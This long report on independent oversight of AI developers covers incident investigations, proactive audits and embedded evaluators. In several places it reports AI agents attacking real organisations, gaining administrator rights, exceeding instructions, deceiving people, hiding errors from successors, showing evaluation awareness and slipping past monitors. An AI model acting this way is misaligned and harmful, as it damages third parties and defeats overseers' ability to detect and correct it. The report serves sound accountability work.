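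To answer both questions, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or rebuild the test environments, and interview staff. It also wanted them to search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour. In a still deeper inquiry, researchers would remove part of the training data, train again and see whether the behaviour goes away, a method called ablation. All this could take weeks or months. METR accepted that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and its work at OpenAI is easiest to defend as an investigation of that kind. But a narrow first investigation needs a follow-up, and the terms of the work did not commit OpenAI to one.

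### The inquiry at Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic is closer to the proposal. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own records, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. It disclosed the incidents on 30 July. On 31 August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning an independent review with METR. It announced a signed agreement in September, by which time it had found a fourth incident.

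| | METR's proposal | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement |
| Transcripts | Complete, or a way to rebuild the incident | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | Includes material from outside the incident period |
| Running the models | All models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Not specified in the announcement |
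| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Causes in training | Searches of training data, possibly ablation | Outside the terms | Not specified in the announcement |

Anthropic's study of its own incidents shows what an investigator can miss without access to the model. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they believed they were in a simulation. It later restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried it most, from various points in its transcript and made the signs of a real internet connection clearer. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in a biased way that let it continue, and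 that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

METR's explanation of the OpenAI agents' behavior rests largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and in messages to one another. This writing may well reflect their actual reasons, and the messages do match their actions. But the team could not repeat Anthropic's experiment on the model that caused most of the damage.

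Anthropic has given METR several claims to test. It says that it found no single root cause in training, that none of the models coordinated with other agents or tried to hide evidence, and that newer models behave better. In one replication, though, the newer models still took seriously harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. METR's list of publications showed no report on the incidents as of 23 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's 5 November report on AI research at Anthropic is a separate project. Eight weeks from early September would have ended in early November, but Anthropic did not say when the work would start, and it promised METR as much time as it needed.

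### Investigators with legal powers

US federal law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent government agency, to investigate civil aviation accidents, whether or not the airline agrees. Its investigators can inspect the wreckage, test parts, copy records and issue subpoenas, and the board decides how far back the inquiry should go. The airline cannot limit the inquiry to the day of the accident and so exclude, for example, a maintenance error three years earlier that contributed to the crash.

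The NTSB still needs the companies' help, because few people outside an engine maker understand its engines. Under its party system, it invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge to join the investigation. These usually include the airline and the manufacturers, and often the pilots' union, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes part by law. The parties send engineers and other specialists but may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. Their staff work in groups under an NTSB investigator, help establish the facts and may propose findings. The board's own staff do the final analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause.

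Parties must also keep the investigation's information confidential. In 2024 Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the inquiry into a panel that had blown off one of its aircraft in flight. The NTSB let Boeing remain a party but cut off its access to investigative information. OpenAI, by contrast, decided what the investigators could see and could redact any non-public information from their report.

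A known weakness of the party system is that a manufacturer helping to establish the facts may also be defending itself in court over the same crash, and it learns those facts before the victims' families do. Federal law reduces this conflict slightly by barring the board's report from civil suits for damages, although courts may use factual material from the investigation. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. The Secretary of Transportation must respond formally to recommendations addressed to the department.

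England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body investigates risks to patients, and it needs people to admit mistakes. The Health and Care Act 2022 lets it enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions. Because a nurse who has given the wrong dose may fear losing her job or being sued, the Act also protects what witnesses tell investigators, and the body may disclose it only in limited circumstances. Someone who wants it for a court case generally has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations and patient safety. The body's reports do not assign blame or decide legal liability.

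AI company employees have no comparable protection when they speak to METR. Anthropic has given its staff permission to share confidential information, so it will presumably not punish them for doing so, but that permission does not bind a court. Official investigations and lawsuits are under way over some of the same incidents, so an engineer who ignored an early warning has good reason to be careful about what she tells a private investigator. A legal protection like the English one would make it safer for employees to speak candidly, but it would also keep some statements from people the company had harmed, so it would need exceptions.

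Legal powers would have solved only some of the problems at OpenAI. An investigator with a subpoena could have extended the dates, examined the company's fixes and demanded access to the locked model under secure conditions. The investigator would still have faced a thousand very long transcripts and AI analysts that treated the claims in them as true. METR was also inventing some of its methods as it went along, whereas aviation investigators have methods agreed over decades.

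### Incidents that nobody notices

An investigation prompted by an incident can begin only if somebody notices the incident. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected Claude's activity. Anthropic found the three initial cases through an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of relevant transcripts, which came to light in August while Anthropic was assembling records for METR's external investigation, before METR had started reading. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January.

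Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those for signs of harm. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers were AI models, which can share the weaknesses that troubled METR's analysts. Anthropic also tested new monitoring tools that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the tools also accepted the model's repeated claims about a simulation.

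The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, and that finding incidents is expensive. A company that searches less will therefore have fewer incidents to report and attract fewer investigations. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told The Indian Express that he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting was voluntary. Mandatory reporting would help with incidents that companies know about and keep quiet. Finding the incidents that companies have missed requires someone to look without waiting for an event, as public auditors that choose their own subjects do.

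Investigating one company at a time can also miss a shared cause. The same outside supplier built all four exercises that went wrong at Anthropic, and The Next Web had earlier reported three breaches at three AI companies that involved one supplier. The supplier is running its own investigation. The NTSB could bring such a supplier into an inquiry as a party and trace a faulty part across airlines. A private investigator has to negotiate with each company separately, and any of them can refuse.

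Even after an incident comes to light, the party that requests the investigation can limit what it covers. OpenAI gave plausible reasons for its start and end dates. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator rights over the system the agents later used for messages, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR's evidence supported the end date, but the terms did not let METR check whether agents had gained those rights earlier. A better agreement would let the investigator follow the evidence past the agreed dates and say publicly when the company stopped it from doing so. Anthropic's terms meet the first condition at least in part, since METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

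## Audit units that choose their own subjects

Governments have long checked public spending through proactive audit units, which do not wait for a request or an incident. The closest equivalents in AI are a nonprofit that examined four companies with their consent, government institutes that test models by agreement, and outside researchers who test public products without asking permission.

### From a list of risks to a return visit

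An audit unit first needs a list of everything it might examine. For a frontier developer, it could build that list from two classifications by Brundage and colleagues. They sort the risks into four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also divide the sources of risk into digital systems, computing hardware and governance. Combining the two gives twelve areas to examine, and a test of whether a model can write attack code covers only one of them.

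The unit then ranks the subjects. *Topic selection*, from the Office of the Auditor General for Western Australia, describes how the state's auditors collect possible topics twice a year, some from worried citizens and members of parliament, and pick the priorities. One criterion is materiality, or how much an activity matters financially, economically, socially or environmentally. The office also wants a balanced programme, so it does not choose topics by size of risk alone. An AI unit could add a criterion for how long it has been since anyone independent examined a subject. Otherwise, a ranking based on known incidents would keep sending auditors to subjects that already get attention.

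Once it has a subject, the unit needs access. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), which examines government spending, has a legal right to see documents and question staff. According to the UK government's *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending* (2015), it still discusses a study's scope and practicalities with the department concerned, and later its emerging findings, before drafting the report. Consultation catches factual errors but also gives the department advance notice of the audit.

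After publication, the unit should check whether anything changed. The British government accepted or partly accepted 96 per cent of the National Audit Office's recommendations in the six years to March 2025, but accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out, and the office runs a public tracker. AI companies change faster than government departments. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic, thorough assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after major events, and automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day. They also want each finding to lapse when its assumptions stop being true.

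### What each design would find

An example with invented numbers shows what a unit gains by choosing its own subjects. Suppose an auditor could examine 100 areas, such as a set of tests, a safeguard or a channel for whistleblowers. Ten of them have a serious hidden problem, and three of those problems will surface without an audit, through an accident or a leak. For simplicity, assume that an auditor who examines an area always finds any problem there.

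A reactive body waits for the three problems to surface and then investigates them. The other seven stay hidden, and the body cannot tell from the three cases how many it has missed.

A unit that inspects 20 areas at random will find two problems on average, because one area in ten has a problem. That is fewer than the reactive body finds, and the unit has about a one in ten chance of finding none. But 70 per cent of the problems it finds would otherwise have stayed hidden.

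Now suppose the unit ranks the areas by risk well enough that six of the top 20 contain a hidden problem, three times the average rate. If the problems that surface by themselves are spread evenly among the ten, about 4.2 of the six are problems nobody would otherwise have found.

| | Areas inspected | Problems found, on average | Problems that would have stayed hidden | Total known after three surface |
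|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive body | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 areas at random | 20 | 2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 20 areas chosen by risk | 20 | 6 | 4.2 | 7.2 |

The last row depends heavily on how well the unit ranks areas. If it ranks them by what has already been in the news, its six problems may include all three that would have surfaced anyway, so it adds only three. The reactive body is also much more efficient, since it finds a problem in every inspection, while the unit that picks by risk uses 14 of its 20 inspections on areas with no problem.

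An audit unit that inspects areas at random can estimate how common problems are overall. Two problems in 20 randomly chosen areas suggest about ten in 100, although such a small sample allows only a rough estimate. A unit that picks areas by risk cannot make this calculation, because the areas it picks are not typical. It would do well to choose most subjects by risk and a few at random, and the random ones would also help it check whether its risk ranking works.

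### Two national audit offices

The NAO and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) both serve a legislature, have legal rights to government records, and decide for themselves how to do their work and what to conclude. They differ in who chooses most of the subjects.

The head of the National Audit Office (NAO), the Comptroller and Auditor General, has "complete discretion" under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* over whether and how to carry out an examination. He must consider certain proposals from the Committee of Public Accounts, the MPs who question officials about the NAO's findings, but need not adopt them. The NAO's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016) adds that he decides the timing and number of examinations and how to report the results to Parliament.

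The National Audit Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) counts 61 value-for-money reports in the year, including investigations. These reports examine whether public bodies have used their money well. One looked at how several departments and local government deal with asylum seekers, and found that the system as a whole was wasting time and money. Much of the trouble lay in how these bodies worked together, so an inquiry into one failure at one department would probably have missed it.

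According to GAO (2025), Congress mandates or requests about 95 per cent of GAO's work, sending it more than 600 new mandates and requests in a typical year. About half the work comes from mandates, which are instructions written into legislation or committee reports, and the other half from requests by committee leaders. GAO's 2017 protocols give priority to mandates, then to requests from senior leaders, then to requests from individual members. GAO keeps only a limited part of its resources for subjects chosen by its head, the Comptroller General.

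Under the American arrangement, each report has a reader who asked for it and may be about to legislate on the subject. The arrangement also helps the party out of power, since the GAO gives equal weight to requests from the majority and the minority. But a subject that neither party has thought of, or that both would rather avoid, has to compete for the small reserve. The requester can also delay a report's public release by up to 30 days, unless the work is mandated.

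The National Audit Office (NAO) can take up an unwelcome or neglected subject without finding a politician to sponsor it. But it can't be sure that anybody wants the answer, and one official's poor choice can use up months of work. The Committee of Public Accounts reduces this risk by giving the reports an audience. The NAO supported 57 of the committee's sessions in 2025-26.

The NAO claims financial benefits of £24 for every £1 it spends, and the GAO claims about $76 for every $1. These figures do not show that requested audits work better, because each office counts its own benefits and the two examine governments of very different sizes.

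For AI, the difference between the two offices may matter less than their shared independence from the bodies they audit. The GAO responds to requests, but they come from Congress, whereas METR's investigation at OpenAI needed the company's consent. Crowe, the firm that audits the NAO, points out in its *2025 Value for Money Governance Review* (2026) that an audited body cannot replace the NAO after a bad report, and that Parliament pays for most of the office's work directly.

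Neither office could simply add AI companies to its list. The *National Audit Act 1983* covers government departments and other public bodies, and GAO considers whether an organisation receives federal funds or carries out a programme under federal law. The British Act also bars the auditor from questioning the merits of a policy objective. Under a similar limit, an AI unit could report that a developer had broken its own safety policy, but not that the policy was too weak. It also could not say that the company should not be building the model at all, which some critics of AI companies would regard as the only question worth asking.

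### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the nearest thing so far to a proactive audit of the AI industry. METR investigated whether AI agents working inside the participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

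METR examined each company as a whole over a set period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, instead of waiting for a new model to come out. This let it look at models the public had never used. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a company are a much more promising way to assess misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at release.

METR first negotiated agreements with the companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR added its own tests and public evidence. It then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential facts METR could use in public. The public report was more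 than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, especially where it was easy to check progress, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Opportunity meant whether the companies' safeguards would let a harmful attempt succeed.

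METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as the models improved.

About seven weeks after publication, OpenAI's agents began organising for their attack on Hugging Face, and the company took days to notice. The attack only partly confirms METR's forecast, because OpenAI had started those agents itself for an authorised test. METR's warning about agents working together without their developer's knowledge did not prevent the attack, but METR published it before any such incident was public, which a body that only reacts to incidents could not have done.

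#### What the companies could still control

Unlike some of METR's earlier contracts, these agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft as notice a week before publication, and made minor corrections and additions in response to comments.

The companies could also influence the result by redacting or anonymising any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. It also avoided conspicuous comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. An auditor should leave out claims it cannot defend, but METR says its need for good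 relations with the companies affected its judgement about which redactions to challenge. Readers therefore cannot treat every omission as a purely scientific decision.

The most serious weakness was that any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its confidential information. A company that saw a damning private report could therefore have dropped out of the public one without readers knowing it had taken part. Elsewhere on its website, METR says it has piloted frontier risk assessments with Amazon as well as the four companies in the report. Amazon's absence from the report may have an ordinary explanation, such as a separate pilot, but outsiders cannot tell under these terms.

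METR acknowledges all this, writing that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A commenter on its summary went further, arguing that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for a first attempt, when METR had to persuade four competitors to join at once. It would be less true if customers or governments came to expect the report, since a company missing from it would then have to explain why.

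METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but its list of publications up to 5 November includes no second edition. The second edition will test the design better than the first did, because a company that disliked its treatment can refuse to take part again, and its absence will be public.

### Government institutes with voluntary access

A government institute can be proactive without depending on companies or donors for money. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both employ or work with technical specialists and can study risks without a company asking them to.

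The institutes' access to unreleased models, however, has depended on agreements with developers. The American institute signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. A company that shares a model before release also largely sets the timetable, since the institute has to do its work between receiving the model and the launch. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it has legal powers to evaluate models.

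An institute inside a ministry is less free to set its agenda than the NAO. When the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The decision shows that the institute does not choose its subjects the way the Comptroller and Auditor General does. Elected ministers are entitled to set priorities for their own department, and the institute may do better work on fewer subjects. But if ministers came to regard a line of inquiry as bad for investment, no law like the 2011 Act would protect it.

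Government institutes have advantages over a nonprofit. They can draw on what intelligence and defence agencies know about subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a company may find it harder to turn away a government than a small charity. The two types of auditor are connected, though. METR lists a partnership with the British institute, membership of the American institute's consortium and technical assistance to the European AI Office. Sharing expertise makes sense when few people have it, but the same people may also share blind spots, so agreement between two of these bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent auditors.

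### Testing without the company's consent

Outside researchers can avoid needing a developer's consent by testing the products it sells to the public. They choose the subject, method and date, and can publish without anyone's approval. The developer cannot withdraw from such a study partway through or redact the results.

To find out whether a chatbot will help someone plan an attack, a researcher has to ask it to, and the company's terms of service may forbid that. The company may respond by closing the researcher's account, which ends the study, or by threatening to sue. Some kinds of testing also carry legal risk under anti-hacking laws, which were written with intruders in mind. A researcher backed by a university's lawyers may go ahead anyway, while one working alone may drop the project or keep quiet about what she found.

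*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that major developers commit to two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith safety research from legal action by the company, and a technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Both differ from the safe harbours that reduce penalties for a company that finds and reports its own violations. The paper considered the companies' own researcher access programmes a poor substitute, partly because the programmes were not independent of the companies.

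It is hard to decide who counts as acting in good faith. A criminal can say that he was testing the safeguards, and a careless researcher can publish a working method for getting around them before the company has fixed the flaw. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend targeted safe harbours that protect only people who follow established best practices and that still leave victims someone to hold liable. They want policymakers as well as developers to act. A company's promise not to sue binds only that company, so a prosecutor or a customer whose data the researcher exposed could still take the researcher to court.

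Even complete legal protection would not let outsiders see much of the company. No customer could have tested the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, for example. Outsiders also cannot read incident logs, interview staff or check whether managers followed their own policy. They are best at finding faults in public products, where thousands of people with different interests will try things no audit team would think of.

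Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, studied audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold algorithm developers accountable, and that much depended on institutions that let third parties play a meaningful role. A safe harbour is one such institution, but somebody must also receive the researcher's findings and have a reason to act on them.

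### Deterrence and what it costs

An audit unit that chooses its own subjects may improve conduct even at organisations it never audits. In 2002 Alan Williams, who chaired the committee of MPs that oversees the NAO, told the Commons that he had asked how more studies could raise "the perceived risk of scrutiny" among public bodies, according to Hansard's *Public Bodies Scrutiny*. The NAO was then producing about 50 value-for-money studies a year. Williams's question is evidence that Parliament wanted this effect, but not that more studies would produce it.

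In the invented example, if a unit inspects 20 of the 100 areas at random each year, any one area has about a 49 per cent chance of a visit within three years. If the unit instead follows the same risk ranking every year, the bottom 80 areas have no chance of a visit, and people who work there may realise it. Deterrence is therefore another reason to choose a few subjects at random. For deterrence to work, discovery must also have consequences for the company, such as a lost customer or a delayed product. A company that can see the findings and then quietly withdraw from the audit has little to fear from them.

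Inspections take time, much of it the company's. In the better version of the example, 14 of the 20 inspections find nothing. A clean result is still useful if the unit explains how hard it looked, but the company's staff have to collect records and answer questions either way. They may have to answer the same questions several times, as Anthropic's staff might when METR and SecureBio review different parts of one risk report. GAO limits duplication by checking what other investigators are doing before it accepts a request, and it can merge requests if the members of Congress who made them agree. AI auditors would find this harder because their confidentiality agreements may stop them from telling one another what they have seen.

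The unit may also need someone to hold it to account for its choices. The NAO answers to the Public Accounts Commission, a group of MPs that sets its budget, examines its performance and appoints its external auditor. Crowe reports that the Commission normally questions the office in public two or three times a year. The NAO's *What are our priorities and how are we doing* sets out its proposed programme and summarises studies in progress, so readers can object if something important is missing.

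METR does not answer to a parliament. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which helps it to do without fees from the companies it assesses. But relying on donors does not oblige METR to explain to the public why it studied rogue deployments before, say, the theft of model weights. METR could answer much of this objection by publishing the subjects it considered, how it ranked them and why it rejected the others. Publishing the whole programme in advance would give companies time to prepare, so an audit unit might announce its criteria and most of its subjects but keep the randomly chosen ones secret until the work begins.

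A company's refusal to give access is harder to fix. Suppose the unit in the example picks its 20 areas by risk, and the company declines access to five of them. If the company knows where its problems are, those five might contain four of its six problems. The unit would then find two problems in 15 areas and might report that the company was in fairly good shape. The unit would do better to publish the list of refusals, but under METR's pilot terms a company could have avoided even that by withdrawing. A resident inspector, who works inside the company and sees what staff see, has a better chance of noticing what the company withholds.

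## Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees. Two months later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, but one of them, Transluce, said its access was not comparable to an employee's. How much this difference matters depends on what the evaluators were looking for.

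### What a test of the finished model misses

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the last checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing is too late and too narrow. Like METR, it points out that a model can do harm before release, and one of its examples is a model that tampers with the training of its successor.

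A model's influence on later models is already a practical concern. According to UA.News, OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with only a few days' access to the finished model would probably have missed this.

Many risks also depend on aspects of the company's procedures that testing the model doesn't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every place where a model runs and how staff respond to an alarm.

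Tests also lose value when a model recognises them, as METR suspected Opus 4.6 did. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that this "evaluation awareness" could let a deceptive model look harmless until its release. An evaluator inside the company can partly avoid this problem by reading records of the model's ordinary work outside tests or by examining its internal workings.

Apollo Research is less sure that evaluators need to examine checkpoints from the middle of training. The need depends on whether scheming is much easier to detect during training than in the final model. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but thinks it likely, and argues that the possibility alone justifies routine mid-training checks. If a model could hide its scheming at every stage, neither testing it during training nor testing the final version would work.

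### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to pace the development of frontier models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give these evaluators employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. But "employee-level" is ambiguous because a new recruit and a head of safety can open very different files.

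Six days later an open letter tried to pin the promise down. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
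- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- The company should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive such findings.
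- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The company may hold back sensitive data that belong to customers and other third parties.

More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Transluce chief executive Jacob Steinhardt and a member of METR's policy staff. Transluce then accepted much weaker terms from OpenAI in November. It may have been right to accept them, since refusing might have meant no access at all, but the decision shows how hard it is for evaluators to hold out for a minimum they have publicly endorsed.

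On 22 September, OpenAI published its own list of four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix what an assessor finds before the assessor publishes. Software security researchers often accept such delays because announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. This reasoning applies less well to other findings. If an assessor discovers that managers ignored a warning, for example, attackers cannot exploit that fact while the company improves its procedures.

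NDTV reported that Anthropic had granted employee-level access to METR, a small nonprofit. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture, with its AI unit Faculty, as an evaluator. A large consultancy can supply more people than METR and is used to handling clients' secrets. But Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, which appears to conflict with the letter's first condition.

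### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI had already tried embedding on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and they found several weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

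The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are more ambitious. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company that studies what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. OpenAI also linked the programme to its promises under the White House Accord.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
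| Question | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, and would anyone notice? | How did models misbehave in one large training run, and what did OpenAI's checks miss? A second assessment will test monitoring. | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour? | What do models' internal workings reveal during training? |
| Duration | Four months | No length given | Six weeks from early December | No end date given |
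| Staff | Six | No number given | Individuals whom OpenAI approves | Interpretability researchers |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from the chosen run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Models and training runs, through Goodfire's own platform |
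| Contact with employees | People OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Discussions with staff, where OpenAI agrees that the work needs them | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers, who are its main audience |
| Publication | Two public reports, with redactions | OpenAI says that reports will follow | One public report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
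| Disputes | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI's general procedure | Contact person, then executives and a board committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly | OpenAI's general procedure |

METR's second assessment is less certain than the table may suggest, because OpenAI described its agreement to that one as preliminary.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models limits Transluce's pilot more than its short length does. Transluce will get access to at least one such model and its raw written reasoning. One of the main reasons for embedding evaluators was the harm that models could do inside the company before release. OpenAI's board committee will see the unpublished results, so they may still change what the company does. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

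Transluce has a clear route for disputes, but it is useful only if it is fast. A dispute over access that took two weeks to reach the committee would use up a third of the pilot.

OpenAI's researchers will use Goodfire's findings to improve safety, but the work is hardly an audit. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. The work could well make the models safer without giving outsiders much reason to trust OpenAI's account of them.

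All four pilots concern alignment and safeguards. None of the evaluators is responsible for finding out whether an OpenAI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for evaluators across several priority risks, and the four organisations work on questions too closely related to meet that request.

### How Apollo's terms work

Apollo built its pilot around the developer's own safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that embedded evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific claims and report the result publicly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) followed a day later with four claims that it thinks every developer must be able to make with confidence:

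- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so;
- the model never attempted it while working inside the company;
- the company would detect any reasoning that led to it.

OpenAI agreed to have Apollo test nearly the same four claims. Apollo will report on the training claim first and cover the other three in a second report. To test the training claim, it can examine records of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to UA.News, these records include the model's available reasoning and the rewards. If a model deceived a grader and got a high reward for it, Apollo could find the attempt and show that training had encouraged deception.

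A single example would disprove the claim that a model never attempted subversion inside the company, but supporting the claim requires looking nearly everywhere, and Apollo may examine only agreed models and periods. Finding no attempts in a short period is weak evidence that there were none over a longer one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model made ten attempts at random moments over a year and Apollo could read two months of records. Even if Apollo recognised every attempt it saw, it would have about a 16 per cent chance of seeing none. If all ten attempts came in a single burst, as the attacks on Hugging Face did, the chance of missing them all would be about 83 per cent.

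#### Interviews and attestation

Apollo's researchers may have substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. An engineer worried about a training run would therefore have to identify herself to the company before she could explain her concern to Apollo. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but this helps less if Apollo doesn't know about the person with the most useful information.

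Apollo also cannot automatically publish what an approved employee tells it. Suppose an engineer says her team switched off a monitor for a week because it slowed training. If Apollo finds proof in the records, it can publish this, subject to redaction. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. Apollo can cite the attestation if OpenAI provides one. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot publish what the engineer said.

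There are good reasons for this rule. Employees misremember things or know only part of a story, and a false claim in a public report would be unfair to the company and bad for Apollo. The rule also discourages false statements, because OpenAI would have to stand behind anything it attests. But it gives the company a veto over facts that only its staff can supply. OpenAI could also attest to something milder than what the engineer described. Apollo would then have reason to doubt the official version but could not publish the engineer's. METR's checklist for Anthropic dealt with this danger better, because employees could read the company's answers and object to false ones.

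#### Redaction and meta-transparency

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo at the start, and can later ask it to redact confidential information from a report, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Again, OpenAI may not hide something merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo found that a model had tried to disable a monitor, OpenAI could not demand that it remove the finding just because it looked bad, but could ask it to cut the confidential transcript that proved it.

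Readers would then have a conclusion they could not check, and would have to trust it based on Apollo's reputation. That is better than losing the conclusion too. The arrangement works less well if OpenAI disputes the finding, because OpenAI can argue from the full record in private while the public cannot see which side the evidence supports.

Apollo's protection is meta-transparency, which means it can explain which questions it could not assess and how redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo regards this as an essential part of the agreement. It differs considerably from OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed excerpts from the company's contracts with assessors, under which OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications. The excerpts treat the agreement's own terms as confidential, so an assessor bound by them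 would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what restrictions it had worked under.

Apollo can report that OpenAI refused a request, but it can only request records that it knows or suspects exist. No drafting can remove this limit on meta-transparency. An evaluator that sees more of ordinary life in the company will make better requests, so the difference between selected access and an employee's access matters most here.

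### Measured against what OpenAI promised

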